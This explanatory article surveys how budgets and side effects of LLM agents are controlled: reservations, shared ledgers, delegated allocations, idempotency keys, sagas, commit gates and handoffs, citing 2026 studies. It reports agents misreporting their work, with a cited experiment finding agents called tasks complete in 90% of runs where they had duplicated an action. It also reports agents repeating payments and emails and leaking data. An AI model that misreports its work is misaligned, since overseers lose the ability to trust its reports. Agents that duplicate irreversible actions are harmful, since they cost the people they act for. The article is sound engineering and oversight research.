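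Khan searched for projects and issues that showed signs of overruns, so Khan makes no claim about how common overruns are. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems and found qualifying reports in 12. Only one person classified those reports, and for more than half of them the only evidence so far is a title and a first comment. Still, the check suggests that the problem extends beyond the projects in the original search.

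Most of the documented losses are modest. The largest in the catalogue, reported by one user, is about $2,150. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a fault in compaction, the step that shortens a long history. Maintainers often fixed bugs quickly, some on the day of the report. But Khan found no overrun that anyone caught before it cost at least one user money.

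A widely circulated story puts the loss from a single runaway loop at $47,000. That is more than twenty times the largest loss in Khan's catalogue, and no entry there supports it. The lack of an entry is weak evidence against the story, because the catalogue covers only public reports about open-source projects, and a company that lost $47,000 might never file one. The $2,150 case is a better example of a documented loss, since Khan traces it to a specific public report.

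### Why a contract can't escape its gas limit

A smart contract can contain any of the loops that Hou and colleagues found, including a retry loop with no maximum. The loop would still end when the gas ran out, even if the contract's author never thought about limits, because the contract's code cannot turn off the charge.

Gas also solves most of the problem of bound coverage, because one limit covers the inner calls too. If an outer contract keeps calling an inner one, as the evaluator did with the writing agent, every call uses gas from the same supply. Docker's shared budgets work much the same way, as do LiteLLM's session caps if every agent in the session sends the same ID. But developers have to turn these limits on, and Docker's dollar cap doesn't cover models without a price.

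Even a gas limit applies to only a single transaction. If a program outside the blockchain keeps resubmitting a transaction that runs out of gas, the sender pays for every failed attempt. The loop stops when the sender's balance runs too low, because the network won't process a transaction the sender can't pay for. Prepaid credit gives an agent's operator the same protection. If the provider bills afterwards, a loop can continue until somebody notices or the provider steps in.

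Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks enforce limits at the level where a loop arises, rather than leave them optional. They also want frameworks to set default budgets, apply them along the whole repeating path and warn developers about loops that no limit covers. These changes would bring agents closer to the coverage of gas, although an operator who controls the harness could still remove the limits.

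## How can a budget be enforced before the money is spent?

A harness can keep an agent within its budget by calculating the maximum cost of the next model call and refusing the call if the remaining budget doesn't cover it. Ethereum makes a similar check before every instruction, using the exact price. Nobody knows the exact cost of a model call until the reply is complete, so a harness has to use an upper bound. The bound can be wrong, and even a correct one doesn't prevent overspending if several agents draw on the same budget at once.

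### What a harness knows beforehand

A model call costs the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. The harness has the whole prompt before it sends the request, so it can estimate the number of input tokens, though only the provider's tokenizer gives the exact count. It can't predict the length of the reply, but it can usually set a maximum. The estimate and the maximum together give an upper bound on the cost of one call.

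The cost of a whole run is much harder to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same coding problems and found that the most expensive run generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026) reports that runs of one task can differ by up to a factor of thirty. It proposes forecasting the remaining cost and updating the forecast as the agent works. This could help a user plan, but a forecast can be too low, and a hard budget needs a maximum.

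### Reserve, execute, commit, refund

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10,000 tokens, and its harness limits each reply to 1,000. The first prompt is about 3,000 tokens long.

1. **Reserve.** The call can use at most 4,000 tokens. The harness checks that this much is available and sets it aside, leaving 6,000.
2. **Execute.** The harness sends the request.
3. **Commit.** The provider reports that the call used 3,400 tokens, and the harness records them as spent.
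4. **Refund.** The other 600 reserved tokens return to the balance, which is now 6,600.

The second prompt includes the first reply and a tool's output, so it has 4,500 tokens. The harness reserves 5,500, the call uses 4,900, and the balance falls to 1,700. The third prompt has 5,200 tokens, and the call could use 6,200 including the reply. The harness does not send it, so the run has used 8,300 tokens. A harness that only checked whether any budget was left would have sent the request, and the prompt alone would have brought the total to 13,500.

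Computer clusters and network gateways have used reservations for decades, as Khan points out.

### Two agents, one balance

Suppose 6,000 tokens remain and two sub-agents running in parallel are each about to make a call that could use 4,000. If both read the balance before either changes it, each finds enough for its own call, and together they may use 8,000. To prevent this, the harness has to check the balance and deduct the reservation in one indivisible step, usually by briefly locking the balance. The first sub-agent then reserves 4,000, and the second finds only 2,000 left and has to wait or stop.

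Many budget tools don't enforce a budget before the money is spent. The source code of liter-llm, a library for calling models, describes the library's "hard" limit as best-effort. Like LiteLLM's session cap, this limit counts a call's cost only after the response, so requests already in progress can together exceed it.

Microsoft found a related bug in TokenOps, its system for controlling what an agent run costs. In a test, a research agent passed its findings to a summarizing agent in a separate process. Each process kept its own count of spending, starting at zero, so a $2 budget for the run allowed each agent $2, and every local check passed. Microsoft moved the count into one ledger that both agents read and write.

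When agents run in separate processes, strictly checking a shared ledger requires a network request before every call, which adds delay. By default, TokenOps avoids this delay by reading a local copy and updating the shared ledger just after the call, so agents running in parallel could still exceed the budget. The check also depends on the ledger being connected. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that if an operator sets an overall budget but connects no database, the gateway skips the check and keeps serving requests.

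The alternative is to divide the budget before the agents start, so that each has a balance nobody else can use. When a parent agent gives tokens to a sub-agent, the software must subtract them from the parent's balance. An early version of the agent library described in *Concordat* (2026) got this wrong by accepting negative amounts, so a parent with 5,000 tokens could give a sub-agent −1,000 and end up with 6,000. The next version fixed the bug.

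### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) formalizes delegated budgets. An agent contract, written as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ), specifies what an agent should do and how many resources it may use. These contracts are unrelated to blockchains.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Inputs | A code repository and the number of a proposed change |
| O | Outputs and their minimum quality | A review that identifies at least 80% of issues correctly |
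| S | Skills the agent may use | Data analysis, but no payments |
| R | Resource limits | 100,000 tokens, 50 outside calls and $5 |
| T | Starting time and maximum duration | Ten minutes from activation |
| Φ | Success criteria, each with a weight | All items processed; accuracy above 95% |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract regardless of success | A resource runs out, or a user cancels |

An agent fulfils its contract when the weights of the criteria it has met add up to a chosen threshold. It violates the contract if it uses up any one resource before then.

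When several agents share a task, their total use of each resource must not exceed its budget, a condition Ye and Tan call conservation. If agent j uses c_j tokens and the whole system has B, then c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n ≤ B, with a similar inequality for money, searches and so on. A coordinating agent ensures this by giving each worker an allocation and keeping the sum within B. It typically holds back 10–15% for coordination and surprises. With 100,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, three workers could have 30,000 each. If one finishes after using 18,000, its unused 12,000 are added to the reserve, which then has 22,000 for the others to draw on.

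A cap of B on the combined allocations limits total spending only if every worker stays within its own allocation. In the paper, a monitor outside the model adds up usage after each action and stops the agent once usage reaches a limit. Ye and Tan acknowledge that this can't prevent a single call from exceeding the budget and only blocks later calls.

They tested the framework in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models:

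| Task | With a contract | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and review code (70 problems) | 50,000 tokens and at most 3 rounds | No token limit and at most 6 rounds | 90% fewer tokens, with 525 times lower variance |
| Research a topic with three agents (50 topics) | Up to 100,000 tokens in total, with limits on each tool | No limits | Allocations never exceeded the total |
| Solve logic puzzles (50 puzzles) | Three modes with 30, 60 or 90 seconds and increasing amounts of reasoning | The modes compared with one another | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
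| Write messages in a crisis (24 scenarios) | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds | No contract | 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality |

In the coding experiment, average use fell from 34,606 tokens per problem to 3,461. Variance is measured in squared units, so its 525-fold drop corresponds to a roughly 23-fold drop in standard deviation, from about 73,000 tokens to 3,200. The baseline standard deviation was about twice the average, which suggests that a few runs with extremely high token use dominated the baseline, and a budget is supposed to stop these runs.

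The token cap probably explains little of the 90% reduction, because the average run with a contract used only 7% of the cap. The contract also halved the permitted rounds, allowed at most six model calls and told the agents how much budget they had left. The number of model calls fell by half, so the average call must have become about five times smaller. The experiment changed all these conditions together, so it can't show which mattered most. The agents with contracts solved 37 of the 70 problems, compared with 42 for the baseline. This difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few problems the experiment could easily miss a real loss of that size.

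In the research experiment, the allocations never added up to more than the total budget, but one agent that was allocated 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The variance in report quality was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but most of this difference came from one disastrous baseline run. Without that run, it was 1.4 times lower.

### Budgets that a program can't copy

Khan's library, token-budgets, uses the programming language to enforce a budget. It makes the budget an affine value, which a program can use at most once, whereas an ordinary program stores it as a number that any part of the program can copy. The library relies on Rust, whose compiler already tracks which part of a program owns each value.

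To spend from a budget, the program exchanges it for a smaller one and a receipt for claiming a refund later. To delegate, it exchanges the budget for two smaller ones. The old budget no longer exists in either case. If a programmer tries to copy a budget, spend it twice or use it after splitting it, the compiler reports an error and the program never runs. Khan wrote nine small programs that each break one of these rules, and the compiler rejected all nine.

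The agent's dollar cap is enforced by ordinary arithmetic during the run, not guaranteed by the compiler. It depends on the estimate being high enough, the provider respecting the output limit and reporting usage honestly, and prices staying the same. Khan simulated a provider that reported half of the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded it, by 138% on average. Comparing the ledger with the true bill after every three calls reduced that average excess to 23%, which suggests that an operator should check the provider's invoices even if the library works perfectly.

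### The delegation race

Khan reproduced the race between parallel agents, a pattern behind 11 entries in the catalogue of overruns, to find out what the affine type adds. Three sub-agents each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and the harness estimated 31. Khan ran each version 30 times.

| Version | Budget | Calls admitted | Runs over budget |
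|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared balance with lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared balance with lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the balance before any recorded a cost, and they spent 69 units against a budget of 60. The versions with a lock admitted one call, because two reservations of 31 units would exceed the budget. Splitting the budget gave each sub-agent 20 units, less than the estimate for a single call, so no calls ran.

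The 30 repetitions are weaker evidence than they seem because Khan set the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero, which made the runs nearly identical. The result shows how the race can happen, but not how often it happens in practice. The unlocked version is safe whenever the budget covers all three calls, so a test with a generous budget wouldn't reveal the bug.

The Python version with a lock also stayed within budget, so careful programmers don't need affine types to do so. The types help a programmer who forgets the lock, because the faulty version won't compile. With a single agent there is no race, and a four-line Python counter using the same estimate did as well as the library, with no overruns in 30 runs. In a separate comparison, Agent Contracts also refused calls in advance and never exceeded the cap. Five common alternatives, including LiteLLM's gateway and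 a cost check that ran after each call, exceeded it in every run. For most developers, checking before the call matters more than the choice of language, particularly since most agent frameworks are in Python.

### The cost of caution

A safe estimate reserves money that the agent won't spend. Khan's default estimator for Anthropic's models counts the bytes in the request and doubles the result. Khan puts the usual reservation at four to six times the actual cost. A business with 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 might have to reserve $3,000 to cover $500 of spending. This matters mainly for prepaid accounts, since otherwise the reservation is only an entry in the harness's own ledger.

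Large reservations also stop a run early. In a trial with Rig, an existing Rust framework for agents, Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a budget of $0.05. The agent completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the harness refused the other 18. The remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost, but the harness was reserving more than five times the actual cost, so it couldn't admit another.

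Better estimates reduce this waste. An estimator that learns from earlier calls lowered the median reservation to 2.11 times the cost. Requesting an exact count from the provider's tokenizer brought the reservation close to the true cost, but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to every call. A harness could use the learned estimate while the budget is ample and request an exact count only when a call is about to fail the check.

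Reasoning models are harder to budget for because they produce long intermediate reasoning, which providers charge for but don't fully return. Khan puts this reasoning at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. According to Khan, the ordinary limit on output tokens doesn't cover it, so the estimate is no longer an upper bound. Khan recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit for each call, with the library only tracking the total across calls. Even then, the reservations were 12 to 40 times the actual cost in Khan's tests with Anthropic's extended thinking.

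### When the reply never arrives

A reservation normally ends when the provider reports the cost. If a process crashes or a message gets lost, the harness can't tell whether the call happened. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that the obvious response, reassigning the allowance after a timeout, can break the budget. A coordinator with a budget for two purchases allows workers A and B one each. B makes its purchase. A sends its request, but the reply gets lost. After a while the coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives its allowance to B, which buys again. Then A's original request goes through, bringing the total to three purchases.

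Waiting longer before the refund doesn't solve this, because a request that failed and a request that is merely slow look the same from the coordinator's side. Zhu and Wang therefore never refund an allowance because of a timeout. Their ledger puts every unit into exactly one of six categories:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

When A's reply gets lost, its unit stays quarantined, and B can't use it. If a receipt arrives, the unit becomes committed. The unit returns to the balance only if the service that makes the purchase proves that the request had no effect and blocks it from taking effect later. If nobody can find out what happened, an administrator can mark the unit as forfeited. This keeps spending within the budget, but part of the budget may be permanently lost. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running long-lived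 agents that follows a similar rule. After a crash, the system marks an unresolved action as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat it.

Zhu and Wang also prove that a shared balance cannot prevent overspending if agents must be able to spend from it while out of contact with each other. Suppose two groups of agents lose contact when both know that one unit remains. Both can then spend that unit, since neither can detect what the other has done. To keep working during a network failure without overspending, the groups have to divide the budget beforehand.

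They checked small models of the protocol exhaustively, the largest with 16,592 states, and found no violations. They ran ten scenarios with two processes and real databases, killing processes nine times at awkward moments, and spending stayed within budget in all ten. When they deliberately added refunds after a timeout, the checks detected the overspending. These tests used no language models or paid services, and the database version didn't include transfers between separate ledgers. The proofs assume a service that recognises repeated requests, reports their outcomes and enforces a maximum charge. If a provider leaves hidden tokens out of its reports, the protocol limits only the reported total.

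### Steering before halting

Refusing a call when the task is nearly complete can waste everything the agent has already spent. Microsoft therefore designed TokenOps to steer a run first and halt it only as a last resort. Steering makes the next call cheaper, for example by switching to a less expensive model or shortening the prompt. After a halt, TokenOps refuses every call in that run until an operator resumes it.

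In Microsoft's demonstration, a research agent received garbled search results and kept searching. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switched the agent to a cheaper model and added an instruction to answer from what it had. When the longest possible reply to the next call would have exceeded the remaining budget, TokenOps lowered the limit on the reply's length. It halted the run when spending reached the cap. Ordinary code makes all these decisions because Microsoft doesn't want the model to decide whether to stop.

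Over 27 trials with two existing agent systems, the average cost fell from $0.068 without controls to $0.014 with them, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The baseline had no mechanism to enforce the cap, so some increase in that number was almost inevitable. Microsoft notes that TokenOps can't determine whether an answer is correct. A cheaper model or a shorter reply may well give a worse answer, and these figures don't measure that. A comparison with a system that only halts would show how much steering contributes beyond halting, but Microsoft reports none.

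### How gas forwarding compares

Ethereum also reserves, commits and refunds fees, as it did for Alice's purchase. A contract that calls another forwards part of its gas, much as an agent delegates part of its budget.

| System | What it checks before a call | How programs share the budget | What happens to the unused part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas forwarding | The exact price of each operation | The caller forwards a share | It returns to the caller |
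| Ye and Tan | The total spent so far | Each agent gets an allocation | It joins a shared pool |
| Khan | An upper bound on the call's cost | The program splits the budget | The program claims a refund |
| Zhu and Wang | The maximum charge for the action | Each branch gets exclusive credit | It returns once a receipt proves the charge |
| Microsoft | The worst case for the next call | All agents use one ledger | It stays in the ledger |

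Gas forwarding needs no lock, because the caller pauses while the inner contract runs. Agents lose this protection when they work in parallel, and parallel work is often the reason for using several agents. Ethereum doesn't need a quarantine either, because an inner call always ends in success or failure, and the network undoes a failed call's changes, so the caller always knows whether the call took effect.

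Smart contracts and agent systems both reserve part of the budget for the caller. Under the 63/64 rule, a contract keeps at least 1/64 of its gas, about 1.6%, at every call, while Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% for the coordinator. The larger share makes sense for agents because a worker, unlike an inner contract, can overrun its allocation, and the coordinator may have to make up the difference.

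The remaining difference is that Ethereum can halt a contract between any two instructions, while a harness normally acts only between model calls, and one call may use thousands of tokens. Ye and Tan argue that closer control would need changes by the providers, such as a way to reserve tokens with a guaranteed limit, or to interrupt a reply and keep the part already written. The agent's code also can't bypass limits set by the provider. But as Khan notes, one provider can't enforce a budget that covers several providers, and its account-wide limits are too coarse to control individual agents within a session, so the harness still has to keep its own ledger.

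## What should happen when an agent's budget runs out in mid-task?

An agent that reaches its budget limit should not start new work, but it needs enough budget left to cancel what it has half finished, or at least to tell somebody about it. A smart contract needs no such reserve, because the network reverts everything the failed transaction did. An agent's emails, payments and deletions remain after it stops, and no harness can undo all of them.

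### A holiday booking, interrupted

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The flight is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the email. Suppose cancelling the car is free and the budget runs out at a different point in each run.

| Last step completed | What remains | What it would take to undo |
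|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Flight | A flight with nowhere to stay | One cancellation |
| Hotel | A trip without a car | Two cancellations and the hotel's fee |
| Car | A complete trip that the customer hasn't heard about | Three cancellations and the hotel's fee |
| Email | A complete trip and a customer who knows about it | The same, plus a second email to correct the first |

If the budget runs out after the agent books the car, finishing is better than undoing, because one short email completes the task. If it runs out after the agent books the flight, cancelling is probably better unless somebody will pay for the rest of the run. A harness that responds to every limit the same way will get one of these cases wrong.

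Reverting protects a contract from this only within one transaction. A contract that spreads its bookings over several transactions has the same problem as the agent, because a revert doesn't undo earlier transactions.

A budget check may also come too late to stop the bookings. Pan's June 2026 essay on tianpan.co, *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped*, points out that caps usually act between model calls. If one reply requests all three bookings and the email, the harness carries out all four before it checks the budget again, so the cap stops further spending on the model but leaves the customer with the trip.

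### When nobody knows whether the last call worked

A time limit can expire while the agent is still waiting for the hotel's reply. The hotel may have made the booking, or it may never have received the request. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, confirms that repeating a call is safe if the fault came before anything outside the agent had changed. The agent often can't tell whether anything had.

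The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The service carries out the request at most once per key and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. An agent that reuses the key can repeat the hotel request without risking a second booking.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how much this helps. Its simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment, keeps a hidden record of every action that takes effect. In 25,930 runs, nine models carried out tasks while the simulation lost replies, delayed requests or delivered them twice. The instructions normally asked for every action to happen exactly once.

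When a request had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first and found the completed action. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs. The agent sees no error in that case, so only a key attached to the first request can help.

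Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of slow requests. A slow request looks the same as a lost one, which is also why refunds after a timeout are unsafe. An agent that resends lost requests will also resend slow ones, and if the delay is long enough, it creates a duplicate.

Waiting before the check works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When every slow request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds got 99% of runs right. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour got only 84% right. With keys available for every action, agents got 92% right under the same varied delays, and the average run took less than a minute of simulated time.

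In Li's tests of four models, offering keys everywhere cut the duplicate rate across all tested faults from 28% to 4%. No duplicates occurred in the 432 cases where an agent resent a slow request with its original key. The remaining duplicates of slow requests came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the second.

The harness is therefore a safer place than the model to create and store keys. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when a second available key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models chose correctly every time.

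A harness can also make things worse by repeating failed requests without telling the model. When Li added software that did this, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The strongest models also duplicated more actions at services that let them look up the result (28% to 31%) than at services that didn't (13%). Without a lookup, they usually asked a human, who could find out what had happened.

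An agent with no budget left can't check, wait or resend. If the harness has saved the unanswered request and its key, a later run or a person can still do so.

### Choosing the next step after an unclear result

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent should do when a service offers no keys or a key has expired. The paper's software keeps a list of every state the outside world could be in, given the replies so far. A filter written in ordinary code checks each action before it runs and rejects it if it could cause a duplicate or another listed harm in any of those states, however unlikely that state is.

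Two small language models were each tested on 29 situations, once with only the evidence and once with a planning program's advice on the next action. The filter applied in both conditions. The models reached a provably safe completion in 9 of 58 runs with the evidence alone and in 30 of 58 with the advice.

In a separate test without language models, the planner and a set of simple rules each completed 28 of 37 situations. The planner took 9.5 seconds in total to choose its actions, and the rules took 0.14 seconds. Advice from the rules might therefore have helped the models just as much, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test that. Their software also had full information about how the simulated services could behave, which real agents don't have.

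### Undoing finished steps with a saga

If the agent knows which steps it has finished, it can try to undo them. In a saga, a pattern that database researchers described in 1987, each step of a long job has a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the finished steps, usually in reverse order.

A compensating action doesn't erase the original. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is over budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and then finds that the flight is non-refundable.

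Their study from September 2026 lists eight ways in which the results of an agent's actions can end up inconsistent, even if every tool works correctly:

| Problem | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice | A service that recognises repeated requests |
| Missing effect | The agent closes an order, but the payment never went through | A reliable way to look up the outcome |
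| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment that never happened | Looking up the outcome before the refund |
| Residue | A non-refundable flight survives a cancelled trip | A dependable way to undo the step, or to hold it back |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before the approval, which is then denied | A preview or a temporary hold |
| Contaminated work | Invitations name a room that another branch of the task has given up | A record of which actions depend on which |
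| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of one document | Something that puts their changes in order |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who sees the offer, and when |

After an unclear result, an agent can err by repeating the action, assuming that it worked, or trying to reverse it. Stopping can also cause problems, because if the action did take effect, it leaves changes behind.

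Compensating actions can also fail or time out, and they may cost money. An agent that starts its saga only after the budget has run out may be unable to finish it.

### Holding actions back until the end

The confirmation email causes trouble only if it is sent too early. Atomix, which Mohammadi and colleagues built, prevents this by handling actions differently depending on whether they can be undone. It makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them. When the agent calls the email tool, a small piece of code around the tool stores the message and returns a notice that it is queued.

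Atomix releases the email at the commit point, once every step of the booking has succeeded. If the task fails before then, Atomix discards the email and cancels the reservations, though the hotel's fee remains. The runtime performs the cancellations, so they don't require another model call.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate on 500 workflows that should have ended without sending an email. The workflows failed because of a tool error, a timeout, outdated information, a veto just before the commit point, or the choice of a different plan.

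| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques for holding actions back also sent no unwanted emails, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. A spent budget wasn't among the five causes tested, but it should trigger the same cleanup if the harness reports it to Atomix as a failure.

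Atomix's advantage in ordinary recovery is less clear. On customer-service tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix finished 17 of 30 cleanly (57%), while restarting from a checkpoint finished 16 (53%). The other methods finished at most 7%.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) applies the same principle to a whole task. The system makes file changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is ready to commit, the system examines everything together, which can catch problems that no single step reveals, such as a message summarising a log file that contained a password.

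Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each with a security risk of this general kind. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped it in time in 14 workflows, and Cordon did so in all 45. The workflows were built around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well it handles other risks.

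The rollback test is closer to a budget halt. In each of 15 trials, an agent took a bad step, the software tried to reverse it, and a check determined whether work could continue. Cordon passed all 15. Restoring files with Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, passed none because it left new files behind. Adding a command to delete those files raised the total to 12.

After a crash, Cordon automatically cancels work that never started and prompts a person to review commands that may have partly run. It resends a message only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't go through.

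In some tasks, an agent can't wait for a commit point before acting. Trofimov and Novikov note that an agent negotiating a price has to send an offer to learn how the other side will respond.

### Why restoring a checkpoint can repeat a payment

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state that a harness can restore after a crash or a halt. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. The harness restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored history doesn't include the transfer, so the agent makes it again, and the recipient gets $1,000.

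With an ordinary program, an idempotency key would normally prevent the second payment, because the restarted program sends the same request with the same key. A restarted agent writes the request from scratch. In the example, it generates a different reference number, so the bank accepts the request as a new transfer. Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical text, because rounding differences on the processor can change the output.

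Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, using the model Qwen3-32B and simulated services. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint duplicated the action, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Restoring can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected it.

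A survey of 12 agent frameworks and products, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once. Users had reported that CrewAI resent emails and that LangGraph tools ran a second time when a run resumed. According to Google's documentation for its agent framework, rewinding a session can't undo effects outside it.

The usual way to resume a LangGraph run with a higher limit also relies on saved progress. Resuming is safe if the saved history includes every action the agent has taken, but the history may lack an action that finished just before the halt.

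ACRFence, Zheng and colleagues' proposed defence, would keep a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If the request had the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the old result instead of running the request. If it differed, ACRFence would block it until somebody explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues haven't built the system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request.

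### What the tools would have to provide

A harness can't supply all these protections by itself. Trofimov and Novikov argue that if a service offers no reliable way to find out an action's outcome, no harness can both finish a task after an unclear result and guarantee that nothing goes wrong. A harness also can't release two irreversible actions at different services as a single unit. If the first email goes out and the second fails, the harness can't recall the first or force the second through. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Atomix.

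Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets developers describe what a tool does. Developers can use four optional yes-or-no hints to indicate whether a tool only reads data, may destroy something, is safe to repeat, or deals with the outside world. The hints have no standard field for an idempotency key, a way to check an outcome, or the name of the action that cancels a booking.

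Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools from the official MCP registry in July 2026. Of these, 74% included at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on all of them. Among the rest, 47% had no hints. A harness that relies on these hints often can't tell a harmless call from one it should hold back. The study didn't run any of the tools, so some may offer better protection than their descriptions indicate.

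### A reserve for winding down

Cancelling a trip or reporting its state takes time and often money, so the harness has to reserve part of the budget from the start. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness that reserves time. If a run may last W seconds and the reserve is r seconds, the agent works for at most W − r seconds and can use the last r seconds to write a handoff note. The reserve must be less than half of W.

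Taking the reserve out of W keeps the agent's total time within the declared limit, as Bhardwaj and colleagues prove. Allowing an extra turn after the limit would be simpler, but the true limit would then be W plus the time the note takes, which the operator can't know in advance. If the note fails, the run still ends as an orderly stop. The emergency stop halts the run immediately, without a note.

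They have built this harness, and their experience with it shows why limits need testing. All 69 of their ready-made loops declared a time limit, but the harness checked it only between attempts. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300, until an unrelated default stopped it. Most of the limits were also far too short. In 65 loops the agent had 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, although a single turn by a real agent took a median of 48 seconds. Nobody had noticed, because the harness didn't enforce the limits during an attempt.

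The handoff note helps the next run continue, but it doesn't cancel the hotel. A reserve for cancellations would have to grow as the agent worked. It would cover one cancellation after the agent booked the flight, then two cancellations and the fee after it booked the hotel.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues for acting even earlier, much as Microsoft's TokenOps does when it steers a run. An agent close to its limit could also ask for more resources. The paper proposes this as a design goal but doesn't test it.

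### Separate limits for irreversible actions

A token budget is a poor measure of how much harm an agent can do. Pan contrasts a 100-token call that deletes a customer's record with 50,000 tokens of reasoning that change nothing. Pan proposes a second account for actions, with four classes: free (such as a search in a test environment), cheap (changes the agent can undo), expensive (payments and messages to customers) and one-way (actions nobody can reverse).

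This proposal might prevent an agent that had used 80% of its tokens from sending an external email, but still allow one that had used 99% to run a harmless search. A strict version could block the confirmation email when it is the only step left. Approving one email at the start of the task would avoid that.

Pan's action account is a proposal. Atomix provides some evidence for the underlying idea, since it also sorts actions by whether they can be undone and holds back the irreversible ones. But this method depends heavily on correct sorting, and 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out when the classification was wrong.

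### A result that names the limit

Whoever takes over an interrupted task needs to know that it was interrupted. The agent's own report isn't reliable enough for this. In Li's experiment, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of runs where they had duplicated an action, and in most of these they didn't list any action as uncertain.

The harness can record why a run halted without consulting the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness names the declared limit that the run reached, but reports a timeout set by the operator's own installation as an error. It separates the two because somebody can raise a budget, whereas an error may mean that the software needs repair.

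A travel agent couldn't work out which bookings to cancel from the reason a task stopped alone. Zhu and colleagues recommend a handoff that lists the requests made, their known effects, the outcomes still unknown, the work remaining and the actions still permitted. In their tests, they counted handoffs separately from completed tasks, but didn't examine whether a person could finish the work from such a list.

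### Blocking the action when a check fails

When a check breaks down, it fails closed if it blocks the action and fails open if it lets the action go ahead. LiteLLM's gateway fails open because it skips its overall budget check when it has no database. Cordon is stricter with tools that can't describe their effects, and either rejects the call or records it as a violation.

One wrong setting can make a system fail open. Atomix relies on developers to declare which data each tool uses. A declaration that is too broad makes agents wait for one another unnecessarily, while one that is too narrow may let conflicting changes through, which happened 66 times in a test of 200.

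Zhu and colleagues tested a filter that fails closed. Over 116 runs, it rejected 440 unsafe proposals, and no run added a new violation of the rules the filter checked. But blocking a bad action doesn't give the agent a better one, and only 39 of the runs reached a provably safe completion.

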